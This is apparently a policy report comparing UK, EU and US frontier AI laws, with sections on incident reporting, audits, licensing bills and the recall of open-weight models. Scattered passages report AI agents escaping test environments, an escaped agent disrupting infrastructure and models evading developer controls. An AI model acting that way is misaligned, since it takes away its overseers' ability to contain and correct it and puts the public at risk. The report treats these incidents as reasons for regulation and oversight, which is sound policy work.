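| Joint Committee on Human Rights, September 2026 | Recommendations | Risks to human rights | Several levels of risk | A single independent regulator | Monitoring by the regulator |
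| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Government bill, not yet law | Serious cyberattacks | Type of service, such as energy, water or data centres | Existing regulators | Checks on cyber security, not on models |
| Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, 2025 | Private member's bill, lapsed | AI in general | None for frontier models | A new AI Authority | Audits by accredited third parties |

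The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposes five approaches that would work together. The most important for frontier developers is a statutory duty to prevent harm. The others are targeted rules for known risks, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 places a general duty on employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and leaves much of the detail to regulations and codes. Parliament could pass a similar duty for AI before anyone had settled the technical standards. However, health and safety law works because inspectors visit workplaces and courts have decades of cases to draw on. A duty on AI developers would start without inspectors or case law, so a court would have to decide what a careful developer would have done, as it would have under SB 1047's reasonable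 care standard.

The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. This would correct a weakness of SB 53, which lets each company set its own risk thresholds. Officials would then have to state, for instance, how much help with a biological weapon is too much, which no legislature has yet done.

If Parliament introduced powers to obtain a model and halt its release, it would also have to create an authority to use them or change AISI's role.

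The Joint Committee on Human Rights makes a more definite proposal for the institution. It wants a single independent body, established by statute, that could set codes of practice, demand transparency and punish wrongdoing. Every company in the supply chain would have to carry out due diligence to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights, and companies with more influence over the system would face heavier requirements. The law would ban some uses outright. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) lists a ban on inferring people's emotions among the committee's 20 recommendations.

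The human rights proposal is much broader than a frontier AI law. It covers face recognition in public places and software that flags workers for discipline, as well as the most capable models. Its definitions would have a firmer legal basis than a phrase like "materially increased catastrophic risk", because courts have a large body of case law on rights such as privacy. The threshold for high risk is harder to set, because the committee wants a regulator to approve high-risk AI in advance, but the risk from a general-purpose model depends on how people use it. A regulator could sensibly approve a tool for profiling prisoners but would struggle to approve every possible use of a chatbot's underlying model, which is partly why the EU wrote a separate chapter for such models.

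A single regulator would also cover many fields, so it would need people who understand employment decisions and policing as well as people who can test whether a model evades its developer's controls. The AI Office's experience shows that having several jobs can leave a regulator little staff time for frontier models.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the proposal most likely to become law soon. The Prime Minister's Office says it will require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours and increase fines for those that cut corners. It will extend the existing rules for services such as health, energy and water to data centres and managed IT providers. In October, according to Butcher, Narayan was planning amendments to tighten how companies that run critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches. After an AI-enabled attack on the Department for Work and Pensions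 in late November, the government now plans its own amendment, which would commit it to review whether the rules should cover government services.

This bill does well on the four tests for its own purpose, since it has legal definitions, a clear list of sectors and existing regulators. But it requires the organisation under attack to report the incident. If an escaped agent disrupted a British water company, the company would have to report it, not the agent's developer. Victims also cannot report attacks they do not notice, and some victims in Anthropic's incidents did not notice them. A developer that ran a data centre in Britain might be covered, but mainly for the centre's security, not for what its models did elsewhere.

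In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee promised to compare the bill with the evidence it hears on companies' safety testing and incident reporting. Amending the bill to require developers to report loss of control would be quicker than starting a new one, but the drafters would still need to define loss of control and decide which developers to include.

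Lord Holmes's bill went further than the committees in that it contained clauses Parliament could have enacted. It would have required ministers to create an AI Authority and to make businesses that develop, deploy or use AI admit auditors accredited by the authority. Nearly all the detail was left to later regulations, and unless those narrowed the audit duty, it would have applied to a shop with a customer service chatbot as well as to OpenAI.

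### The government's case for waiting

Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out four principles for AI at a hearing on 30 November, recorded in the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026). He said humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps based inside the laboratories, should check that developers are managing the risks. AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

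Burnham wants other countries to agree to these principles in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. AISI will publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham acted partly on a letter in which AISI warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though AISI also described this as highly uncertain.

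The case for an international approach is that most frontier models come from the United States and China. In a BBC interview on 6 December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests. According to Business Quarter, he argued that Britain could do little on its own to restrain development abroad, and that trying might leave it without the technology it needs to deal with the risks. British organisations increasingly get AI through software subscriptions and cloud services, so a developer that delayed a British release could affect many industries at once.

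The need to defend against cyberattacks partly supports this argument. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. If a testing rule delayed British defenders' access to the newest models while attackers already had them, it could make the country less safe until the delay ended.

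Ministers have not ruled out legislation. Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in a letter that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Burnham has also kept open the option of introducing protections before the international talks finish. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. The public statements fit that description. Narayan was preparing to say that the companies could not be left to regulate themselves, and less than two months later Reynolds opposed the most obvious alternative.

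### The case against waiting

The committees mainly reply that Britain is already exposed. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants protections in place before the risks materialise, and argues that responsibility should rest with those best able to prevent harm. In response to the economic argument, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says it believes that people and businesses will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and that the summer's incidents have damaged that trust.

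At the November hearing, Byrne gave another reason to doubt voluntary arrangements. He said that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe, according to the transcript he published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). A company may have good security reasons for a redaction, but a government without a legal right to the full text has to take those reasons on trust.

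Metreweli's speech, the day before Reynolds's interview, made the government's position more awkward. She called for independent researchers to have access to advanced models, including open-weight ones, before their commercial release, and compared this with safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals. She wanted this to become an established requirement of AI development, which could come from an international agreement as well as from a British law, so her proposal does not directly contradict Reynolds. But it suggests that the government's own security services are also concerned about untested models.

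OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's Code of Practice and still operate in the EU, which weakens the claim that regulation drives models away. This is weaker evidence for the UK, which is a smaller market with less bargaining power. Britain's loss of early access to American models in September also weakens the claim, because Britain had no testing law at the time.

Reynolds's objection is also much stronger against some rules than others. Requiring AISI's approval before a model goes on sale could delay British releases by weeks. A duty to give AISI access by the day of release would cause little delay, and a duty to report serious incidents would cause none. American developers may soon have less reason to resist incident reporting, since President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that they must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits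 Times. The government could therefore legislate for access and reporting while it negotiates over any rule that resembles a licence.

### Could AISI become a regulator?

Companies cooperate with AISI partly because it lacks enforcement powers. A developer that lets AISI examine an unfinished model risks an unwelcome finding but not a fine. If AISI could impose penalties, the developer's lawyers would probably want to approve each answer, and its engineers would volunteer less information. AISI might also find it harder to act as what Cavanaugh and Camilleri call an honest broker between countries. That role matters more now that Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other governments.

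The AI Office provides some evidence on this because it holds informal talks with companies and can also fine them. Companies kept supplying documents voluntarily after August. When the office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents insufficient, it could demand more, which AISI could not have done. Four months is too short to show whether companies have become more guarded.

Parliament could avoid much of the problem by giving regulation and testing to separate bodies. Britain already separates similar jobs in aviation, where the Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines and the Air Accidents Investigation Branch establishes why crashes happen without assigning blame. A small AI regulator could have the power to demand access, require reports and impose fines, and AISI could run the tests for it. The law would have to specify which of AISI's findings the regulator could use as evidence,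 because companies would still treat AISI as the regulator if all of its findings could be used.

Independence is another reason to separate the regulator from AISI. AISI reported one of the summer's incidents, and it could not credibly investigate its own tests. It is also part of a government department, whereas the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an independent body. A new regulator would also need strict rules on outside interests. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, complained to Narayan that Matt Clifford planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency, while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. She called this a clear conflict of interest.

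The smallest useful law would give AISI a right of access and change nothing else. It would need to define which models it covered. Parliament could use the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so that companies had to calculate only one figure. Parliament could also adopt the Commission's rule on what access includes, which covers a model's weights, among other things. A body other than AISI, such as a court, would have to impose the fine for refusing access.

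A full regulator would need many more people. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff and suggest that private firms could do more of the work. AISI would help set the requirements for testing AI in sensitive areas such as critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service, which certifies testing laboratories in other fields, would approve firms that met them. Setting requirements would go beyond AISI's present remit as a research body, so ministers would have to widen it. An accredited firm would still need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, unless Parliament gave it a right of entry.

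## Are the newer state laws and the bills in Congress better prepared?

New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law based on SB 53. Unlike California, New York gave an office the power to write binding rules, and Illinois requires a yearly independent audit. Neither law takes effect until January 2027. Three proposals in Congress would go much further by letting the federal government block dangerous models, but the Commerce Department would first need standards, testers and money.

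### What New York and Illinois changed

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed or operated in New York | The same as California |
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Cal OES | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
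| Who enforces | Attorney General | A new office in the same department, and the Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from January 2028 |
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for most provisions |

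New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains. She signed the final version in March 2026. It identifies large developers by revenue, whereas the first version used compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that the final text has no audit requirement and no protection for whistleblowers, so New York is no better prepared than California on audits and worse prepared on whistleblower protection.

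The main improvement is the new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator for banks and insurers. The office can make rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It could probably specify, for example, how much detail a safety framework needs, which no Californian agency can do. The department has relevant experience, since its cybersecurity rules already require banks and insurers to report certain breaches within 72 hours. But it knows much more about banks than about AI models, and the office had neither a name nor staff when Hochul approved the act.

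New York has at least decided that large frontier developers must pay for the office, through assessments that cover the cost of supervising them. If the office employed 20 specialists at $250,000 each and supervised five developers, each developer would owe $1 million a year. The companies could easily afford that, and the office would not have to compete with schools and hospitals for money. Hiring the specialists would still be difficult, because the same companies want to hire them.

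MultiState notes that covering only models developed or operated in New York may help the law survive a legal challenge. The restriction could also exclude a research model that a company trains and tests only in California, though a chatbot that New Yorkers use should be covered.

Both states shortened the deadline for incident reports, but this does little for cases like the Hugging Face attack, in which nobody was hurt. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows California's and New York's definitions. If a theft of model weights or a loss of control has to cause injury before it counts as a reportable incident, a 72-hour deadline speeds up reports but does not require more of them. New York's office could clarify a vague phrase such as "loss of control", but it cannot use a rule to remove a condition in the statute.

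### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements*, written before the signing, the state's emergency agency runs the reporting system and issues guidance in consultation with the Attorney General. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

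In Illinois, the framework and audit duties start later than the law's other duties (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), and audits begin in January 2028. Auditors have about 18 months from the signing to prepare, much less than under the draft of SB 53 that would have delayed audits until 2030. California's work may help, because the state must publish criteria for its own independent verification organisations by May 2027, and an organisation that meets them could offer its services in Illinois.

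Illinois requires companies to hire an auditor, but the field still lacks agreed criteria for the most important decisions. Even so, the audit should catch obvious failures, such as a missing risk assessment. At present, these are discovered mainly when a watchdog compares a company's documents or an employee speaks up.

The White House may create demand for auditors before Illinois does. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If the companies comply, auditors will have a year of practice before the Illinois duty begins. But the deadline leaves only a few weeks to agree on what an auditor should see, so the first contracts may be narrow.

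### Is disclosure enough?

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, compared the three state laws in October. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This is a strong argument on readiness, because a duty to publish a framework works from the first day, while a required test may be out of date before the regulator finishes writing it.

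Supporters of stricter laws reply that disclosure leaves the companies in charge. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said that "the companies write their own rules" while their models break out of test environments (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Pritzker presented the Illinois law as compatible with growth and spoke of "guardrails for responsible innovation" (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026).

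These positions are closer than they sound, because later laws can build on a starting point. The Illinois audit keeps the frameworks flexible and checks whether companies follow them. This addresses part of Jacobs's complaint without writing a technical standard into law, but it doesn't address the rest, because each company still chooses how much risk to accept.

Companies also complain about having to follow several state laws. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork", but DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from the audit. A developer can probably use one framework for all three states and set its internal deadline for incident reports at 72 hours. So far, following all three laws is a fairly small burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

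### Three proposals for a federal regulator

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who would test models | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill led by Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Independent verification organisations | A government order against a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Bill introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, on 3 December | Independent verification organisations | Lack of approval |
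| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | A failure to meet federal standards, or a decision by the Commerce Secretary |

All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The department already has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. The US government also already tests some models before release, as September's dispute over British access showed. A federal regulator would therefore start with more technical experience than Cal OES had.

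The FRONTIER Act would need the least preparation of the three. Trahan and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced the original version in July, but Obernolte has not formally joined the November revision. The July version, as described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), would have created an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports, register developers, and license the independent organisations that check them. The Commerce Secretary would have appointed this officer, which should be quicker than Senate confirmation.

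The July text improved on SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Its four categories match California's, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that three of them require no harm, so a loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. Under that definition, OpenAI would have had a much weaker case for not reporting the Hugging Face attack.

An earlier draft from June, the Great American AI Act, dealt with another problem in California's law. Its definition of catastrophic risk did not require the deaths or damage to come from a "single incident", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. So a fraud against a million people could count. But the draft left out deception of the developer, which the July bill restored.

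The July bill left much of the detail to the Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, including the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the licensing of verification organisations. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), the confidential reporting system was also due within 180 days. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues, so the regulator has one fewer hard question to settle and companies have more freedom to set their own limits.

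The July bill would also have protected the licensed organisations from most lawsuits over harms they assess, except those over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. This protection could bring more firms into a small market, since one mistaken judgement about a frontier model could otherwise bankrupt an auditor. But it would also remove one reason for auditors to be careful. The bill's intended safeguards were licensing and a yearly report from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, on whether the auditors remained independent of the AI companies.

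Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further by requiring developers to obtain a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, so companies would be familiar with it. But unlike a company that receives an informal request, one that is refused a statutory licence will want to know which criterion it failed and how to appeal.

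The SAFE AI Act would demand the most of the government. Its evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal as well as external use, which would cover the unreleased models that are a major problem under the EU's rules. CAISI could require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing a model, and to maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim believes this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

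A limit on inputs is fairly easy to check if it refers to compute, because the developer has logs. A limit on the growth of capabilities needs an agreed scale for measuring them, and benchmarks that models quickly master make a poor scale. "Meaningful" human oversight would need a definition too, or an engineer who approves 500 changes a day without reading them could count as providing it.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This part of the Act could work almost entirely through existing courts and lawyers. A company in Hugging Face's position could sue, and a judge would decide the case on evidence about what the agents did and what damage they caused. No official would have to set a capability threshold first. However, liability only helps after an attack, and only if the victim notices it.

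### Money and time

Even if one of these laws authorised spending on the regulator, Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate appropriations law. The essay *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* argues that the July bill hardly set up the office meant to run it. That is a serious weakness because the bill relied on this office to write three sets of rules within six months.

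Suppose Congress passed the proposals on 1 July 2027. If the revised FRONTIER Act kept the July deadlines, its rules would be due on 28 December 2027. Verification organisations could then apply for licences, and the first assessments would follow some time in 2028. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, on 1 January 2029. Hashim calls this delay the draft's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but for the first year and a half those orders would be based on whatever CAISI could already find out.

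The 180-day deadlines look optimistic. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. That law covers many more companies than a frontier AI law would, so its rules are harder to write. But the government has decades of experience with cyberattacks and only a few years with AI agents that escape from tests.

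### Why approval takes more preparation than disclosure

A regulator that approves models has to do three things that a regulator of disclosures can mostly avoid.

A licensing law has to set a pass mark. If a company discloses that its model helped novices with 40 percent of the steps in making a dangerous pathogen, readers can disagree about what that means, but a licensing official has to decide whether 40 percent is too much and apply the same standard to the next company. SB 53 leaves this decision to developers, and the EU's Code of Practice largely does too.

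The regulator also has to run the tests or judge tests run by others. If six developers each released one model a quarter and each review took 30 days, there would be 24 reviews a year, or about two in progress at any time. With ten specialists per review, 20 would be enough on average. But releases come in clusters. Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them on 22 September, and three reviews at once would need 30 people. The SAFE AI Act would add to the total by requiring reviews of internal models. Under the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills, independent verification organisations could take on much of this work, but the regulator would have to license them first and understand their results.

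The regulator's last task is to decide by a deadline, and the law must specify what happens if the regulator misses it. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, which the Institute for Security and Technology analysed in June, would have made a CAISI evaluation compulsory but let the developer release the model if CAISI did not finish in time. The institute concludes that such a rule constrains developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to evaluate their models. If CAISI had too few staff to finish, a developer could simply wait for the deadline to pass and release the model.

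The opposite rule, which bars release until the regulator approves the model, keeps the safeguard but makes others bear the effects of the regulator's delays. Hospitals and banks might wait months for a model that could repair their software, and a developer would have reason to lobby for weaker tests. Officials would face considerable pressure to approve models quickly, particularly if a Chinese competitor had just published the weights of a similar model.

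Delays by a regulator disrupt a disclosure law less than a licensing law. If New York's new office is three months late with its rules, developers still have to publish their frameworks, whereas a similar delay at a licensing office means that either untested models go on sale or none do. This is a reason to build testing capacity before the licence becomes compulsory, and it makes the SAFE AI Act's 18 months easier to defend than Hashim allows. It is less of a reason to delay incident reports, which need little more than a definition and a secure mailbox.

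### Will federal law replace the state laws?

Congress can preempt state laws, meaning it can override them or stop states from regulating a subject, but it had not done so for frontier AI by early December 2026. Proposals to do so have become narrower. In summer 2025, Obernolte supported a moratorium that would have displaced nearly all state laws aimed specifically at AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The June 2026 draft would have preempted state rules on AI development in general. The July FRONTIER Act limited preemption to transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting.

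Those three subjects make up most of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. But Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits, praised the narrower preemption and the "strong auditing provisions" in a statement collected by Capitol Releases.

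The June draft also drew some pushback from companies over its audit and data-sharing requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. By December, none of the three leading proposals would have preempted stronger state laws. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling".

For readiness, the timing of preemption matters more than the principle. If Congress had passed the July bill and preemption had begun at once, the states would have lost their reporting rules while the Under Secretary was still writing the federal ones. A federal floor avoids that gap. It also lets California's reporting channel, New York's office and the Illinois audits continue, so a federal regulator can learn from them.

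The drawback is duplication, since one escaped agent could lead to reports in Sacramento, Albany, Springfield and Washington. California and New York have prepared for this by letting officials accept a suitable federal standard for incident reports in place of the state's own. A single federal form could serve several governments, as long as the federal definition of an incident is at least as broad as the states'.

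Uncertainty about preemption can also discourage preparation. An audit firm deciding in 2027 whether to train staff for Illinois needs to believe that the duty will still exist in 2028. The July bill would at least have replaced state audits with federal ones, so auditors could still have used their training. New York's specialists would have had less assurance, because much of their office's work could have moved to the federal government.

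LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists that bill as still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. But bills lapse when a Congress ends, and this one ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the New York and Illinois laws take effect. Trahan and Schiff will have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors still have to turn their discussion draft into a bill.

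## Which of the gaps that officials reported do the laws close?

The longest official list of gaps in frontier AI law comes from the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which named ten on 18 November 2026. As written, the EU's rules close three of them, and SB 1047 would have closed four. SB 53 and current British law close none. Regulators and testing bodies have described other problems that are not on the list. The most serious is that tests of frontier models can give misleading results.

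### Who reported what

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has been the most open about the limits of current methods. In its 12 October guidance, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI wrote that AI progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a company is still developing a model. It set out the practices and controls it considers most urgent, and hopes they will later inform formal technical standards. AISI is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers, so the guidance is advice to companies and does not specify which powers AISI would want from Parliament.

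There is less public information about individual models. In January, Narayan was asked whether AISI had received the latest OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta models before their release, as it had with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. The minister replied that the government does not give a running commentary on testing. MPs have also struggled to get a response from AISI. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026), writing under its older name, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that its July request for a meeting was still unconfirmed after almost two months.

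Three other British regulators described their powers to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) cannot approve or refuse an AI product before its launch, and neither can the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. William Malcolm of the ICO said that organisations must consult it about high-risk uses of personal data, but that it has "no veto as such". Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications and online safety regulator, said that its powers apply when somebody deploys AI in a sector it regulates. Computer Weekly counted at least 13 British regulators with some responsibility for AI, none dedicated to it.

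The EU's AI Office and California's agencies have published very little about what they lack. The European Commission maintains that the AI Office is ready. Cal OES has explained why the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53 but has published no assessment of its own capacity. In California, the recommendations that Newsom announced in November come closest to an official admission of a gap. They include an emergency shutdown power, which implies that the state does not already have one.

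This silence is weak evidence either way. A regulator has little reason to disclose its weaknesses to the companies it supervises, except when it is seeking funding. Parliamentary committees can speak more freely, but they depend on what their witnesses tell them. In October the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then AISI and senior officials. Byrne, its chair, said afterwards that the officials had admitted the government still had not decided how or when to act. A month earlier, the chair of the House of Commons science committee had asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face attack, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

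### The committee's ten gaps

The committee thinks Britain relies too heavily on goodwill, and several of the ten gaps follow from that view. This is why it lists model access, incident reporting and the power to stop a model separately. Its concern about internal use and containment is consistent with the summer's escapes from test environments.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee makes recommendations on every gap. It also wants the government to publish a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws will work together. Without this strategy, Parliament could pass a reporting duty in one bill and an access power in another, with different definitions of a frontier developer.

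The committee assessed only British law. The marks below also apply its list of gaps to the EU and California, and the committee might mark some of those laws differently. "Closed" means the text contains a binding duty or power aimed at the gap, even if nobody has used it. "Partly closed" means the text covers only some cases or leaves the main decision to the company. The marks for SB 1047 describe only its wording, because the bill was vetoed and closed no gaps in practice.

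| Gap | EU rules | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | UK today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Partly closed: four specified risks, but companies set the tiers | Partly closed: figures for critical harm, but no measure of "unreasonable" risk | Partly closed: figures for catastrophic risk, but companies set capability thresholds | Open: no definition |
| Model access | Closed: Article 92 evaluations | Open: officials could obtain documents but not models | Open: no right to test | Open: AISI tests by agreement |
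| Independent verification | Partly closed: outside evaluators under the Code, with two exceptions | Closed: yearly audit | Open: no duty to use outside evaluators | Open: no duty |
| Internal use and containment | Partly closed: the Commission's guidelines cover some internal use | Partly closed: security and shutdown duties before training, but no risk assessment before testing | Partly closed: regular summaries of internal-use risk | Open: no duty |
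| Safety evidence before release | Closed: duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk | Closed: assessment, and no release with an unreasonable risk | Partly closed: published summary, but no minimum standard | Open: no duty |
| Incident reporting | Partly closed: serious incidents, with a dispute over unreleased models | Closed: 72 hours, without proof of injury | Partly closed: 15 days, but few incidents without injury qualify | Open: no duty on developers |
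| Power to stop | Closed: restriction, withdrawal or recall under Article 93 | Partly closed: court orders at the Attorney General's request | Open: fines only | Open: no power |
| Irreversible release | Partly closed: assessment before release, but no way to recall copies | Partly closed: duties extended to modified versions, but shutdown excluded outside copies | Open: no extra duty for published weights | Open: no duty |
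| Liability and redress | Open: fines, but no compensation for victims | Partly closed: damages claims by the state; negligence claims remained possible | Open: fines only | Open: most duties fall on users |
| Whistleblowers | Partly closed: confidential channel to the AI Office | Closed: protection for employees who reported a breach or an unreasonable risk | Partly closed: protection for safety staff | Partly closed: general employment law |

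The EU's rules give officials more control over a model, through the right to test it and the power to withdraw it, while SB 1047 would have sent more information out of the company, through audits, incident reports and employees. A law that combined the two would close six of the ten gaps, leaving those on risk thresholds, internal use, irreversible release and liability.

### Where the laws and practice diverge

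The mark for model access is misleading. The EU has a legal right to test models, but the AI Office had announced no evaluations by early December. AISI has no such right, yet Narayan told Parliament in 2026 that it had tested more than 30 models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to Narayan, AISI's findings led companies to change models before release. British officials have probably learned more about unreleased models through voluntary access than EU officials have through their legal power.

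The legal right matters when a company refuses, which is most likely when it expects a bad result or has a release date to meet. Without that right, AISI has to keep the companies' goodwill. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder.

Britain may be able to close the gap in independent verification by extending a power it has already created. The ICO's Malcolm told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Data (Use and Access) Act would let his office compel witnesses for the first time and require a technical report from a third party, at the provider's expense. The regulator would then not need its own specialists for every case. But the ICO's remit covers only personal data, so it could use the power to require reports to find out whether a company tested a model for bias, but probably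 not to check a claim that the model cannot help with a biological weapon. Parliament could give a frontier AI regulator the same power to check safety claims.

The laws define disasters in figures or words, but none of them sets how much risk of a disaster is acceptable. The clearest limit so far is a proposal from the Joint Committee on Human Rights. According to Rijo, it would prohibit developing or providing very powerful AI systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to evade effective human control. This would set the acceptable level of that risk close to zero. The ban would be hard to apply to development, because nobody can test whether a model evades control until the model exists. A regulator would need an earlier warning sign, such as the results of a smaller model from the same developer, and would have to defend its forecast in court.

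Redress is weak everywhere, and a legal right alone may not fix this. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, told the human rights committee about an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. He had a claim under existing law but could not have afforded to go to court without the EHRC's support. Someone harmed by a frontier model would have a harder case, because the evidence would be in the developer's logs. A right to compensation would work better if developers also had to preserve those logs and hand them over.

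### What can a regulator do once the weights are public?

A developer can switch off a closed model, which runs on its own servers, but not the copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that open-weight models are easy to adopt and hard to control once released. It adds that Chinese developers are producing more and more of them. Because these models are cheap, those built abroad could become widely embedded in the British economy before officials understand their risks.

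A regulator has little time to act, as a rough calculation shows. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A one-gigabit-per-second connection, which many businesses and some homes have, can download it in a little over two hours. If a thousand people did so on the first day, an order issued in the second week would have to deal with at least a thousand copies, and more if those people had passed any on.

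A recall under the AI Act would still have some effect. The provider would have to remove its own download page and stop offering the model as a service in the EU. The order would not directly bind everyone with a copy, but a bank or hospital would probably stop using a recalled model, if only to limit its own legal risks. Large hosting sites might also remove their copies.

These effects depend on people wanting to obey the law. A recall could work reasonably well for a model that gives patients dangerous medical advice, because most of the harm would come through honest businesses. It would do much less about a model that helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, because rogue actors would keep their copies. The committee cites a warning from Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, about such actors' interest in AI for both purposes.

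Fines are also harder to enforce against companies based abroad, because a company with no office, staff or customers in the EU has little reason to pay one under the AI Act. Ofcom faces a similar problem under the Online Safety Act. Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that large technology companies have a stake in Britain and generally respond to regulation, while smaller and riskier services based abroad lack the same incentive. Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to restrict access to those services, but as of February it had not yet tested this power. A similar order could block a model's download page, but not a copy on another site or a hard drive.

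The decision that matters is therefore the one before release, and the laws ask for quite different things at that point:

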